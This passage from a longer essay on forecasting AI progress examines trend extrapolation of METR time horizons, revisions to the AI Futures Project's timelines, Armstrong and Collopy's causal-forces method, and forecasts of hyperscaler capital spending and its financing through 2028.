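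All this assumes that the process stays the same, with one drift and one level of noise per technology. Some of the 53 series contain clear breaks in trend, and since the test includes them, the measured errors already reflect breaks of ordinary size and frequency. The choice of technologies is more of a worry. Nuclear electricity dropped out of the study because its cost rose, and nobody forecasting in 1960 would have known to leave it out. The test therefore flatters extrapolation somewhat. (Expert opinion did badly here too. Forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.)

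Basing a forecast on a known cause instead of on time helps only a little. Wright's law, for example, links a product's cost to the total number of units ever made. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the law forecasts only slightly better than a plain time trend, and the two methods usually err in the same direction by similar amounts. This is presumably because production tends to grow steadily, so it carries much the same information as the date.

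### Applying the formula to AI

In this model the estimated drift is the total change divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last values. Sixty AI models released over two years therefore give no better estimate of the slope than the first and last alone. A better estimate requires more years of data, although more releases do help in estimating the noise. METR's straight-line fit treats every deviation from the trend as temporary. Some deviations surely are, because a model's score on a few long tasks is partly luck, but if others are permanent, METR's intervals for the doubling time are too narrow. Short trends, such as those that begin in 2024, are affected most. With three yearly changes or fewer, the formula for an estimated K gives no finite answer.

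Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are noisier, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A horizon that doubles every seven months improves at a rate of 1.19, which would put K at about 0.92. This applies the relation outside the data it was fitted to, since the fastest technology in the data set, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84, and a time horizon isn't a cost. The estimate still gives a rough idea of how surprised to be by the horizons measured in 2026.

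Extending METR's original seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon gives about five and a half hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was then about 40 hours, seven times as long. For a forecast 19 months ahead based on six yearly changes, the formula gives a standard deviation of a factor of 3.7. The forecast therefore missed by one and a half standard deviations, and a random walk would produce a miss at least that large about one time in eight. By this reckoning, the miss was an ordinary forecast error and does not refute the seven-month trend.

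### How often technologies jump

A random walk with normally distributed shocks almost never makes an enormous leap, but some technologies have made one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for sudden jumps, measuring each in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at once, and Grace counts five more clear cases of between ten and a hundred years. The AI Impacts (2015) list, last updated in 2021, has 53 events that are smaller or less certain than the top ten.

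The ten large jumps that AI Impacts found in 37 trends are less alarming than they would be in a random sample, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps and, as Discover reported, offered people $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. The trends also cover long periods. If they average a century each, which is only a guess, ten large jumps amount to one in every 370 years of record, or about 0.3% a year for any one trend. The rate for a technology picked at random should be lower still. Farmer and Lafond, who did not select for jumps, found little evidence of extreme errors in their data.

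By this measure, AI's recent surprises are small. METR measured a near-doubling of Anthropic's pace, which amounts to about one extra year of progress, whereas even the five lesser cases required ten. Yet it moved some forecasts by years, because a faster rate, if it lasts, brings every later milestone forward. Such changes in rate are much more common than jumps, and a forecaster who watches only for jumps will miss them.

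### Trend lines against a crowd

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, tested whether it helps to have people forecast changes in a trend. A crowd of forecasters on its platform, Foretell, predicted 16 metrics that an algorithm had also projected from past data. To compare metrics in dollars with metrics in percentages, CSET divided each departure from the projection by the width of the projection's 95% interval.

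Trade between the United States and China in 2020 shows how the scoring works. The projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd expected $510 billion, a departure of −0.8 interval widths from the projection. The actual figure was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5. The crowd's error was therefore 0.3 interval widths, and the projection's was 0.5.

Over all 16 metrics, the crowd's mean error was 0.34 and the projection's was 0.56. The crowd did better on eight metrics and worse on three, with five near-ties. This is weak evidence that the crowd is more accurate, because if the two methods were equally good, the crowd would still do better on at least eight of the eleven metrics that weren't near-ties about one time in nine. CSET warns that the sample is small and that some questions stayed open after some of the relevant data had come in. The timing also favoured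 the crowd. In 2020 its members knew about a pandemic that the historical data could not reflect, and one of the two largest departures was in the share of software jobs that allowed remote work.

Two of the crowd's biggest misses were on questions about the US Defense Department's spending on AI. The crowd expected contracts and grants to be well above the projection, but they came in below it. It also expected funding for facial recognition companies to stay on trend, but that funding fell sharply. Although these are only three questions, they are the ones most closely related to AI investment.

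### Forecasts of AI that came in low

In the best-known early tests of AI forecasting, people underestimated progress. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, and it solved about 50%. The benchmark was only months old, so they had no trend to extend, and the error came from their judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave AI about a 2% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that score in July 2025.

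Longer-range forecasts have changed a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report that the latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous survey. The surveyed researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, and rewording a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Even a forecast that gets the causes right can get the date wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of computing power, but concludes that its central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible.

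Forecasts based on judgement have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing good arguments for a burst of progress in 2025, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, which might have taken METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, only somewhat faster than the historical rate of every 210 days. Simply extrapolating the trend would have predicted that year's progress better than the arguments for a burst did.

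On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. The model also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks thought to take people more than eight hours. Within about a month of her forecast, Cotra was guessing that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

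Her error came mostly from her choice of trend. Each line below starts from the 4 hour 49 minute time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, and uses a doubling time from METR's original tasks.

| Trend fitted to models | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours |

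Cotra adjusted her forecast in the right direction, but only from the slowest trend line to near the middle one. GPT-6 Astra reached the top of her range, about 40 hours, with more than three months of the year left. Her second guess may prove somewhat high, since one more doubling at METR's latest rate would take the time horizon to about 80 hours by the end of December.

In AI, the shortest window gave the best forecast for 2026, which fits poorly with Farmer and Lafond's advice to use as much history as possible. One would expect this result if the process had changed, but it could also be luck. Nobody could have known in early 2025 that the short window would do best, and a forecaster who always trusts the latest two years will eventually extrapolate a temporary surge.

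### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts often enough to show why they change. When it released a new forecasting model in December 2025, it lengthened its timelines. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, rather than in 2027 as in the scenario, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, but that the group's real expectations had been later than 2027 from the start.

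In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and by August the project put it at 70–90%.

The forecasts for two milestones show how fast the predicted dates moved. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, an AI that the company would rather keep than its human researchers.

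| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | around the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

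Much of the April change came from the trend line. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), the group switched to METR's revised tasks and added new models. Its estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for his colleague Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. On a plain exponential, that cut removes 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months of a total shift of about a year and a half. This split is rough because the project's model isn't a plain exponential. Lifland's date moved at least as far, and the post mentions no change in the time horizon he thinks is needed.

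By August the group had two more ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. The simplest version of the programmer method depends partly on judgement, though it looks mechanical. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted for one unusually strong model, implied that the gain from AI was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower. With his other assumptions, a doubling time of five months puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, while 3.6 months would put it around November 2027.

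Three months later the group revised its timelines again. METR had judged that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, though it thought the company's pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive used, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

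Extrapolating a straight line would also have missed this speed-up, because it assumes a constant pace. The August model allowed for AI accelerating its own development, but the modellers chose settings that made the observed speed-up look very unlikely, so this error was in their judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and that Greenblatt, who had overestimated progress in 2025, underestimated it in 2026, expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A follow-up essay, *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that many forecasters were correcting for evidence they should have used months earlier. It puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

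That complaint is partly fair, since Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. But the November revisions depend heavily on one estimate that outsiders can't check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. When several forecasters revise their forecasts in the same direction after reading the same document, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the document itself.

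The reversal also looks sharper in the medians than in the full forecasts. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. That range already included very early dates, and anyone who planned around January 2030 was assuming a precision that Lifland had not claimed.

Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against. Forecasts of benchmark scores, the Olympiad and time horizons do resolve within a year or two, and for those, extrapolating a simple trend has been fairly accurate about a year ahead, though it has usually predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasters have revised their dates for automated coders and researchers, but those dates have not yet been tested. If the new medians are about right, the first test will come in 2027.

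## How are opposing forces identified before they show in the data?

Extrapolating past data can't reveal a force that has not yet acted, so a forecaster needs outside knowledge of what drives the series and a rule for using it. Otherwise, the forecast will drift towards what the forecaster already believed. The American forecasting researchers J. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy developed and tested the main formal method for doing this.

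### Causal forces and contrary series

*Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) defines "causal forces" as the combined effect, up or down, of everything that influences a series' trend. An analyst puts each series into one of six classes.

| Class | Direction in which the causes push | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up, whatever the recent trend | Unit sales of computers |
| Decay | Down, whatever the recent trend | Cost of making computers |
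| Opposing | Against the recent trend | Inventory as a share of sales |
| Regressing | Towards a known average | A baseball player's batting average |
| Supporting | With the recent trend | House prices, perhaps |
| Unknown | Unclear, because the causes are obscure or conflict | Exchange rates |

Inventory faces opposing forces because large stocks are expensive to hold and small ones leave customers waiting, so managers cut stocks that grow too large and rebuild those that shrink too far. *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, 2001) reports finding no series, among hundreds, with supporting forces, which reinforce a trend in either direction. AI investment might be a candidate, since rising revenue attracts investors and falling revenue would drive them away.

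The analyst chooses the class before looking at the forecast, by listing the factors likely to matter over the forecast period and judging their net direction. This usually takes less than a minute. Armstrong and Collopy (2001), in *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces*, chose growth for a series called "Production of cement in Turkey" based on little more than the series title. Two people coding 126 series separately agreed on 81%, but they would have agreed on roughly half by chance because about two-thirds were growth series.

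The forecaster then compares the class with the recent trend. If both point the same way, the forecaster extends the trend in full. If the trend runs against the direction in which the known causes push, the series is called contrary. For example, a company's sales may have fallen for three years although its market is growing and it advertises heavily. Armstrong and Collopy's rule is not to extrapolate such a trend but to predict no change from the latest value. The forecaster doesn't have to predict a reversal.

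Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the rule with a bet. In 1980 Julian Simon offered to bet that the real price of any natural resource would not rise. Paul Ehrlich accepted and picked five metals whose prices had been rising. Armstrong and colleagues put metal prices in the decay class, because mining and transport improve and people find substitutes. Simon won on all five. But Armstrong and colleagues published this classification long after they knew who had won, so the bet doesn't test the rule.

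### How much the rule helps

Armstrong and Collopy tested the rule on 20 contrary series from the M-Competition, a public contest between forecasting methods. They compared a no-change forecast with Holt's exponential smoothing, a standard method that extends the recent trend. Ignoring the trend reduced the median error from 8.3% to 6.8% one year ahead (an 18% reduction) and from 19.9% to 11.9% six years ahead (a 40% reduction).

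Four other data sets gave nearly the same result, with errors reduced by 17% over 943 short-range forecasts and 43% over 723 long-range ones. These totals overstate how much the researchers tested anyone's judgement about causes. Of the 943 short-range forecasts, 688 concern US Navy personnel numbers, and the researchers treated all of them as contrary. Another 121 concern Chinese epidemics, which they counted as contrary whenever growth was slowing. An analyst's view of the causes decided whether a series was contrary in the remaining 134. For these series, the rule cut short-range errors by about a fifth and long-range errors by 36% in one data set and 55% in the other.

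Only about a fifth of the economic forecasts involved contrary series, so the average gain across all the forecasts would be under 4% at one year and almost 9% at six years. The rule works best with annual data, long forecasts, fairly stable series and causes that are easy to identify. When the coders disagreed or were unsure, using their classifications in a larger system for combining forecasts made six-year forecasts slightly worse.

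The classes also help to predict the direction of errors. In 671 contrary forecasts, Armstrong and Collopy found that 81% of Holt's errors were in the direction the causes pushed, rising to 89% for forecasts six years ahead. The forecasts overlapped and came from only 20 series, so they are weaker evidence than 671 independent forecasts would be. Still, the result favours shifting the uncertainty range in the direction of the causes over widening it equally on both sides.

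In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015), Everette Gardner of the University of Houston raised the most serious practical objection, which is that the rule assumes a forecaster can detect a change in the causes as it happens, or predict it. It is also unclear how long a contrary trend must last before it counts as the new normal. The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip shows the difficulty. The price of an ageing chip looks like a decay series, so the rise in 2026 makes it contrary, and under the rule a forecaster would expect no further rise. But if demand for AI agents is now the stronger cause, the series belongs in the growth class and the forecaster should extend the rise.

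Gardner prefers to let the data decide how far to trust a trend. His damped trend shrinks each successive step by a factor φ between 0 and 1. On a logarithmic scale, with g as the yearly growth, the forecast h years ahead is

log x(t+h) = log x(t) + g · (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

With the damping parameter φ at 0.9, a quantity that has doubled every year is forecast to grow 13-fold in the next five years instead of 32-fold, and to level off at 512 times its present size. *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing* (Gardner, 1999) found that the damped trend performed about as well as Armstrong and Collopy's full system of 99 rules. On 90 series, its average median error one year ahead was 2.8%, against 3.0% for the rules. Six years ahead, it was 14.8%, against 11.9%. Knowledge of causes, which the rules use, seems to add little to accuracy one year ahead and perhaps something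 six years ahead.

Neither method would give much warning of a slowdown in AI trends. Time horizons and data-centre spending have strong growth forces and have been rising, so a forecaster following Armstrong and Collopy's rule would extend both trends in full. The classes record only the net direction of the causes, so a series can slow sharply and still be correctly classed as growth. Fitting a damped trend to a steep, smooth series gives a φ close to 1, which means hardly any damping. Forecasters need other procedures to detect an opposing force that is getting stronger but doesn't yet outweigh the growth forces.

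### Splitting a series into factors

When causes conflict, a forecaster can split the series into parts that each have one dominant cause. Deaths on British roads, for example, equal the distance driven times the deaths per kilometre. Traffic grows as people drive more, and the death rate falls as cars and roads become safer. *Decomposition by Causal Forces* (Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, 2005) reports tests of this approach on 12 series, including road accidents, computer sales and cigarette production. Nine of the series wholly or partly met two conditions: each part had consistent causes, and forecasters could predict each part fairly accurately. For those nine, splitting cut the median error by more than half.

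The computing power behind an AI model splits in a similar way:

effective compute = spending × computing power per dollar × efficiency

where efficiency is how much an algorithm achieves with each operation. Suppose that in one year spending doubles, computing power per dollar rises 1.4-fold and efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 8.4-fold. If investors stop increasing their spending, it still grows 4.2-fold. The forecaster asks what limits each factor separately: capital for spending, chip design and manufacturing for computing power per dollar, and research for efficiency.

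Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. If the forecasts for two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. In tests on British road data, Armstrong, Adya and Collopy found that splitting a forecast into factors cut errors by 16% where preliminary checks favoured it, and raised them by 42% where the checks did not.

The factors may also share a cause. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked through such a case. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency, and that researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which also take compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then in the long run

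growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute, λ measures how much experiments contribute to progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If all three stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. A forecaster who treated efficiency as independent of compute would predict a milder slowdown.

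Whitfill and colleagues combined this with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the same horizon at 80% reliability is delayed by seven years. To check that γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. The horizon rose with compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, with some flattening at the top. But this check does not test their most disputable assumption, that computing power, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. If AI systems can do much of that labour, algorithmic efficiency could keep rising after compute growth slows.

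### Dating a shortage

If a trend needs some input, a forecaster can calculate when it would need more than exists. Let D be current demand, with doubling time d, and S the current supply, with doubling time s. If demand is growing faster than supply, the lines cross after

t = log2(S/D) / (1/d − 1/s)

*AI and Compute*, a CSET brief by Lohn and Musser (2022), applied this reasoning to the cost of training. The compute used by the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. On that trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train. After a little under 16 more doublings, in June 2026, training one model would cost more than American GDP. If the price of computing halved every two years, this would happen only 11 months later, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years at the latest.

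At this growth rate, doubling the supply delays the crossing by only 3.4 months. Changing the growth rate has a much larger effect. With a doubling time of six months, the same calculation puts the crossing near the end of 2029. Growth must slow by the date of the crossing at the latest, and it usually slows earlier.

Lohn and Musser were right about the trend in compute. No developer spent the equivalent of US GDP on a model in 2026, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* notes that compute for the largest models already appeared to be growing more slowly at the start of this decade. But AI capability kept improving quickly. The limit on how fast compute could grow did not limit progress, which could also come from better algorithms and chips.

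The usual weak point of this procedure is substitution. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that developers would be training models on as much text as the entire public stock of human writing sometime between 2026 and 2032. They also named ways around the shortage: generating text with models, transferring knowledge from fields with more data, and learning more from the same data. Supplies can also grow as people look for more. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy cite a report estimating that world oil reserves rose by 72% between 1976 and 1996, even as people kept burning oil.

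### Asking who loses

In many of the series that Armstrong and Collopy class as opposing, the trend harms someone who can act against it. Employers raise pay when more staff leave, and health officials vaccinate when an epidemic spreads. A forecaster can look for such reactions by listing who loses if the trend continues, what each of them can do, and how much and how soon that would slow the trend. For example, people living near a planned data centre can oppose its permit, but a lender who doubts that the project will be profitable can refuse credit, which may work faster.

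People who lose from a trend have a motive to oppose it, but not necessarily the power. A million customers who each pay slightly more for electricity may never organise, while the few companies that gain from the trend will lobby to protect it. The Hudson Institute essay on forecasting confidently predicted that rich Western countries would act quickly against pollution, but also warned that the speed of political responses is often very hard to project. This procedure is therefore better for identifying plausible opponents than for predicting when they will act.

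### Choosing early signs in advance

Forecasters can also decide in advance which observations would call for a new forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend such triggers for governments. For example, planners should revise the assumptions behind slower scenarios if AI systems independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Forecasters can choose triggers for a slowdown in the same way.

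A fall in orders for new data centres would be a useful early sign because, given how long they take to build, it would be visible long before growth in working capacity slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a developer can rent less than $30 million of chips almost at once, but waits one to two years for a $3 billion data centre and two to three years for one costing $10 billion to $30 billion.

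A sign's value depends on how often it gives a false alarm. Suppose that growth slows sharply in one year out of ten, and that orders fall before 80% of slowdowns but also in 20% of ordinary years. When orders fall, the chance of a slowdown is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. That is about three times the normal risk, but a slowdown is still less likely than not. With only a few years of AI data, nobody can estimate these rates well, and a forecaster who dislikes what a sign implies can find a reason to dismiss it. This is harder to do if the forecaster has written down beforehand what threshold would trigger a revision and how the forecast would change.

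### Three series compared

The table applies these procedures to two capability series and one safety series, with one opposing cause for each.

| | Time horizons | Data-centre spending | Philanthropic safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving cause | More compute and better algorithms | Expected revenue from AI | Donors' wealth and concern about AI |
| Class of causal force | Growth | Growth, possibly supporting | Unknown |
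| Factors | Spending × computing power per dollar × efficiency | Capacity built × cost per unit | Total giving × share for AI safety |
| Opposing cause | Each doubling of compute costs more than the last | Residents object to new sites | Other causes compete for the same donors |
| Kind of countertendency | Limit | Reaction | Rival force |
| Early sign | Developers' orders for computing power grow more slowly | Authorities refuse or delay a rising share of sites | Safety's share of next year's grant budgets falls |
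| Evidence against | Compute slows but horizons keep their pace | Refusals rise but spending keeps its pace | The share falls but grants keep their pace |

Safety grants are in the unknown class because donors' wealth and the competition for it could push the trend either way. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy recommend extending such a trend cautiously, reducing it as the forecast gets longer. Competition from other charitable causes has held safety grants down throughout the record, so a forecaster should adjust the trend for it only if donors change how they divide their money. Other forces also oppose growth in each series. Long building times limit data-centre spending, for example, and a safety field with too few people and projects may be unable to use larger grants well.

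### The force that anyone can name

The main danger in looking for opposing forces is that an analyst can always find one, since every expansion costs money, meets diminishing returns and provokes some opposition. CSET named diminishing returns and the costs of training and running larger models as pressures against scaling, and inferred that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. The pressures were real, but companies went on to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres. Even experts can wrongly assume that a real opposing force will be strong enough to stop a trend. The Hudson Institute essay observes that an expert who can't imagine the next innovation may accuse less expert people of ignoring "countervailing forces", when they have correctly assumed that someone will find a way.

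Long lists of obstacles make the problem worse. Suppose an analyst names ten independent obstacles and gives each a 10% chance of ending a trend in any given year. Together they imply a 65% chance that the trend ends within a year, and less than one chance in a thousand that it lasts seven years. METR's trend in time horizons has lasted about that long, so an analyst who made such a list in 2019 would have been far too pessimistic. The past is a weaker guide to limits that are only now getting close, but the analyst has to show that they are close.

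An opposing force belongs in a forecast when the analyst can give a mechanism, a size, a date and a test. Without these, the analyst can use it to explain a slowdown afterwards but not to predict one. Whitfill and colleagues supply all four. They argue that better algorithms depend on experiments, which need compute. In their model, halving the growth in compute halves the growth in time horizons. They expect this to happen around 2028, when OpenAI's compute growth is projected to slow. If compute growth slows as projected and time horizons keep growing at their old pace, the model is wrong. The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't settle whether their model is right, because it came two years before the projected slowdown.

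## What could slow the growth of AI investment and computing power?

Whitfill and colleagues expect compute growth to slow around 2028, but so far the spending behind it has accelerated. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta had combined capital spending of more than $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion planned in January.

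| | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October | Capital spending, July–September | Free cash flow, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

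Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* takes those figures from the Financial Times. Microsoft's plan may cover a different year from the others, since *微軟資本支出低於預期*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, gives $170 billion as the plan for the twelve months to June 2027.

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The totals are $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, so growth rises from 73% in 2025 to 87% in 2026. Amazon has promised to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. UDN puts Alphabet's 2027 spending above $300 billion, although TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* quotes the chief financial officer as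 saying only that it will "increase significantly".

Analysts expect a sharp slowdown after that. Vanguard's chart shows a consensus that spending will rise 42% to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. But analysts' forecasts for 2026 were too low, which gives little reason to trust the plateau. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) reported a widely shared forecast that the four companies and Oracle would together spend a little over $600 billion in 2026, which the four will pass without Oracle. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July.

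Computing capacity has grown faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it every year. Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average is raised by 2023, when the capacity added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in total capacity will slow towards that rate. Dividing 2.5 by the 1.7-fold yearly growth in spending implies that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did the year before, close to the 30% annual price fall that Wiblin reports.

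The largest training runs have grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. As of mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that run cost around $700 million. A single run is a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

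### When spending would reach 5% of American output

US output is about $32 trillion a year, so $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' plans, is 2.3% of it. If their spending grows by a fraction s each year and output by 5% (including inflation), the share reaches 5% after

n = ln(5 / 2.3) / ln((1 + s) / 1.05)

years. Epoch AI puts the trend in hyperscalers' capital spending at 70% a year. With s at 0.7, n is 1.6, which makes 2028 the first full year above 5%. Growth of 84%, the latest year-on-year figure, also gives 2028. Growth of 42% gives 2029, and 20% gives 2032. On the analysts' plateau, the share stays between 3% and 3.5% until 2030 and never gets there.

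The 5% threshold is arbitrary. The companies also build outside the United States, import many of their chips and spend perhaps a quarter of the money on things other than AI. But a stricter measure changes the date very little. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* counts only investment within the US economy, which was 1.4% of output in the first quarter of 2026. At 70% growth a year, that share would reach 5% in the autumn of 2028.

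The date is more useful for estimating how much money the trend would require. The four companies would need funding for about $2.1 trillion of spending in 2028.

### Revenue, debt and investors' patience

Until recently the companies could pay for their data centres out of their own earnings. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the quarterly filings of the four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On these trends, capital spending overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

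The extrapolation was right about the date. The four companies' combined free cash flow that quarter was about −$26 billion. Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. The trend implied that free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that Alphabet's first turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's followed in the third, although one bad quarter doesn't establish a trend.

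If both trends continue to 2028, capital spending would grow by a factor of 2.9 and cash flow by a factor of 1.5. If the two are roughly equal in 2026, the companies would have to raise about $1 trillion from outside in 2028 alone. For comparison, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

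Lenders will supply such sums only if they expect AI to earn them back. In spring 2026, direct revenue from AI was about 15% of capital spending on AI, according to the blog post *AI Capex Arms Race*. If revenue triples every year while spending grows 70%, the two will be equal in the second half of 2029. If revenue instead grows 7.5-fold a year, the pace that You and Bye found for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, revenue will match spending by the summer of 2027. Matching capital spending would not be enough to make the investment profitable, because revenue must also cover staff and electricity.

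AI developers often have to buy computing capacity before they know what demand will be, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. Buying too much cuts into their profits, and buying too little sends customers to rivals. A company that fears falling behind therefore has a reason to keep spending even when the returns are doubtful.

Investors have started to object. After the October results, the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%. Alphabet's fall may partly reflect disappointing advertising revenue, but the share price of Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, barely changed. Meta's operating margin also fell from 40% to 20% in a year, because its costs rose 68% while its revenue rose 26% (Meta, 2026).

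The companies investing in AI could not stop spending quickly even if they wanted to. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital spending came to 121% of its operating cash flow, and that it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock. Alphabet has also signed purchase commitments worth $924 billion, and such contracts keep spending up for a while after enthusiasm fades.

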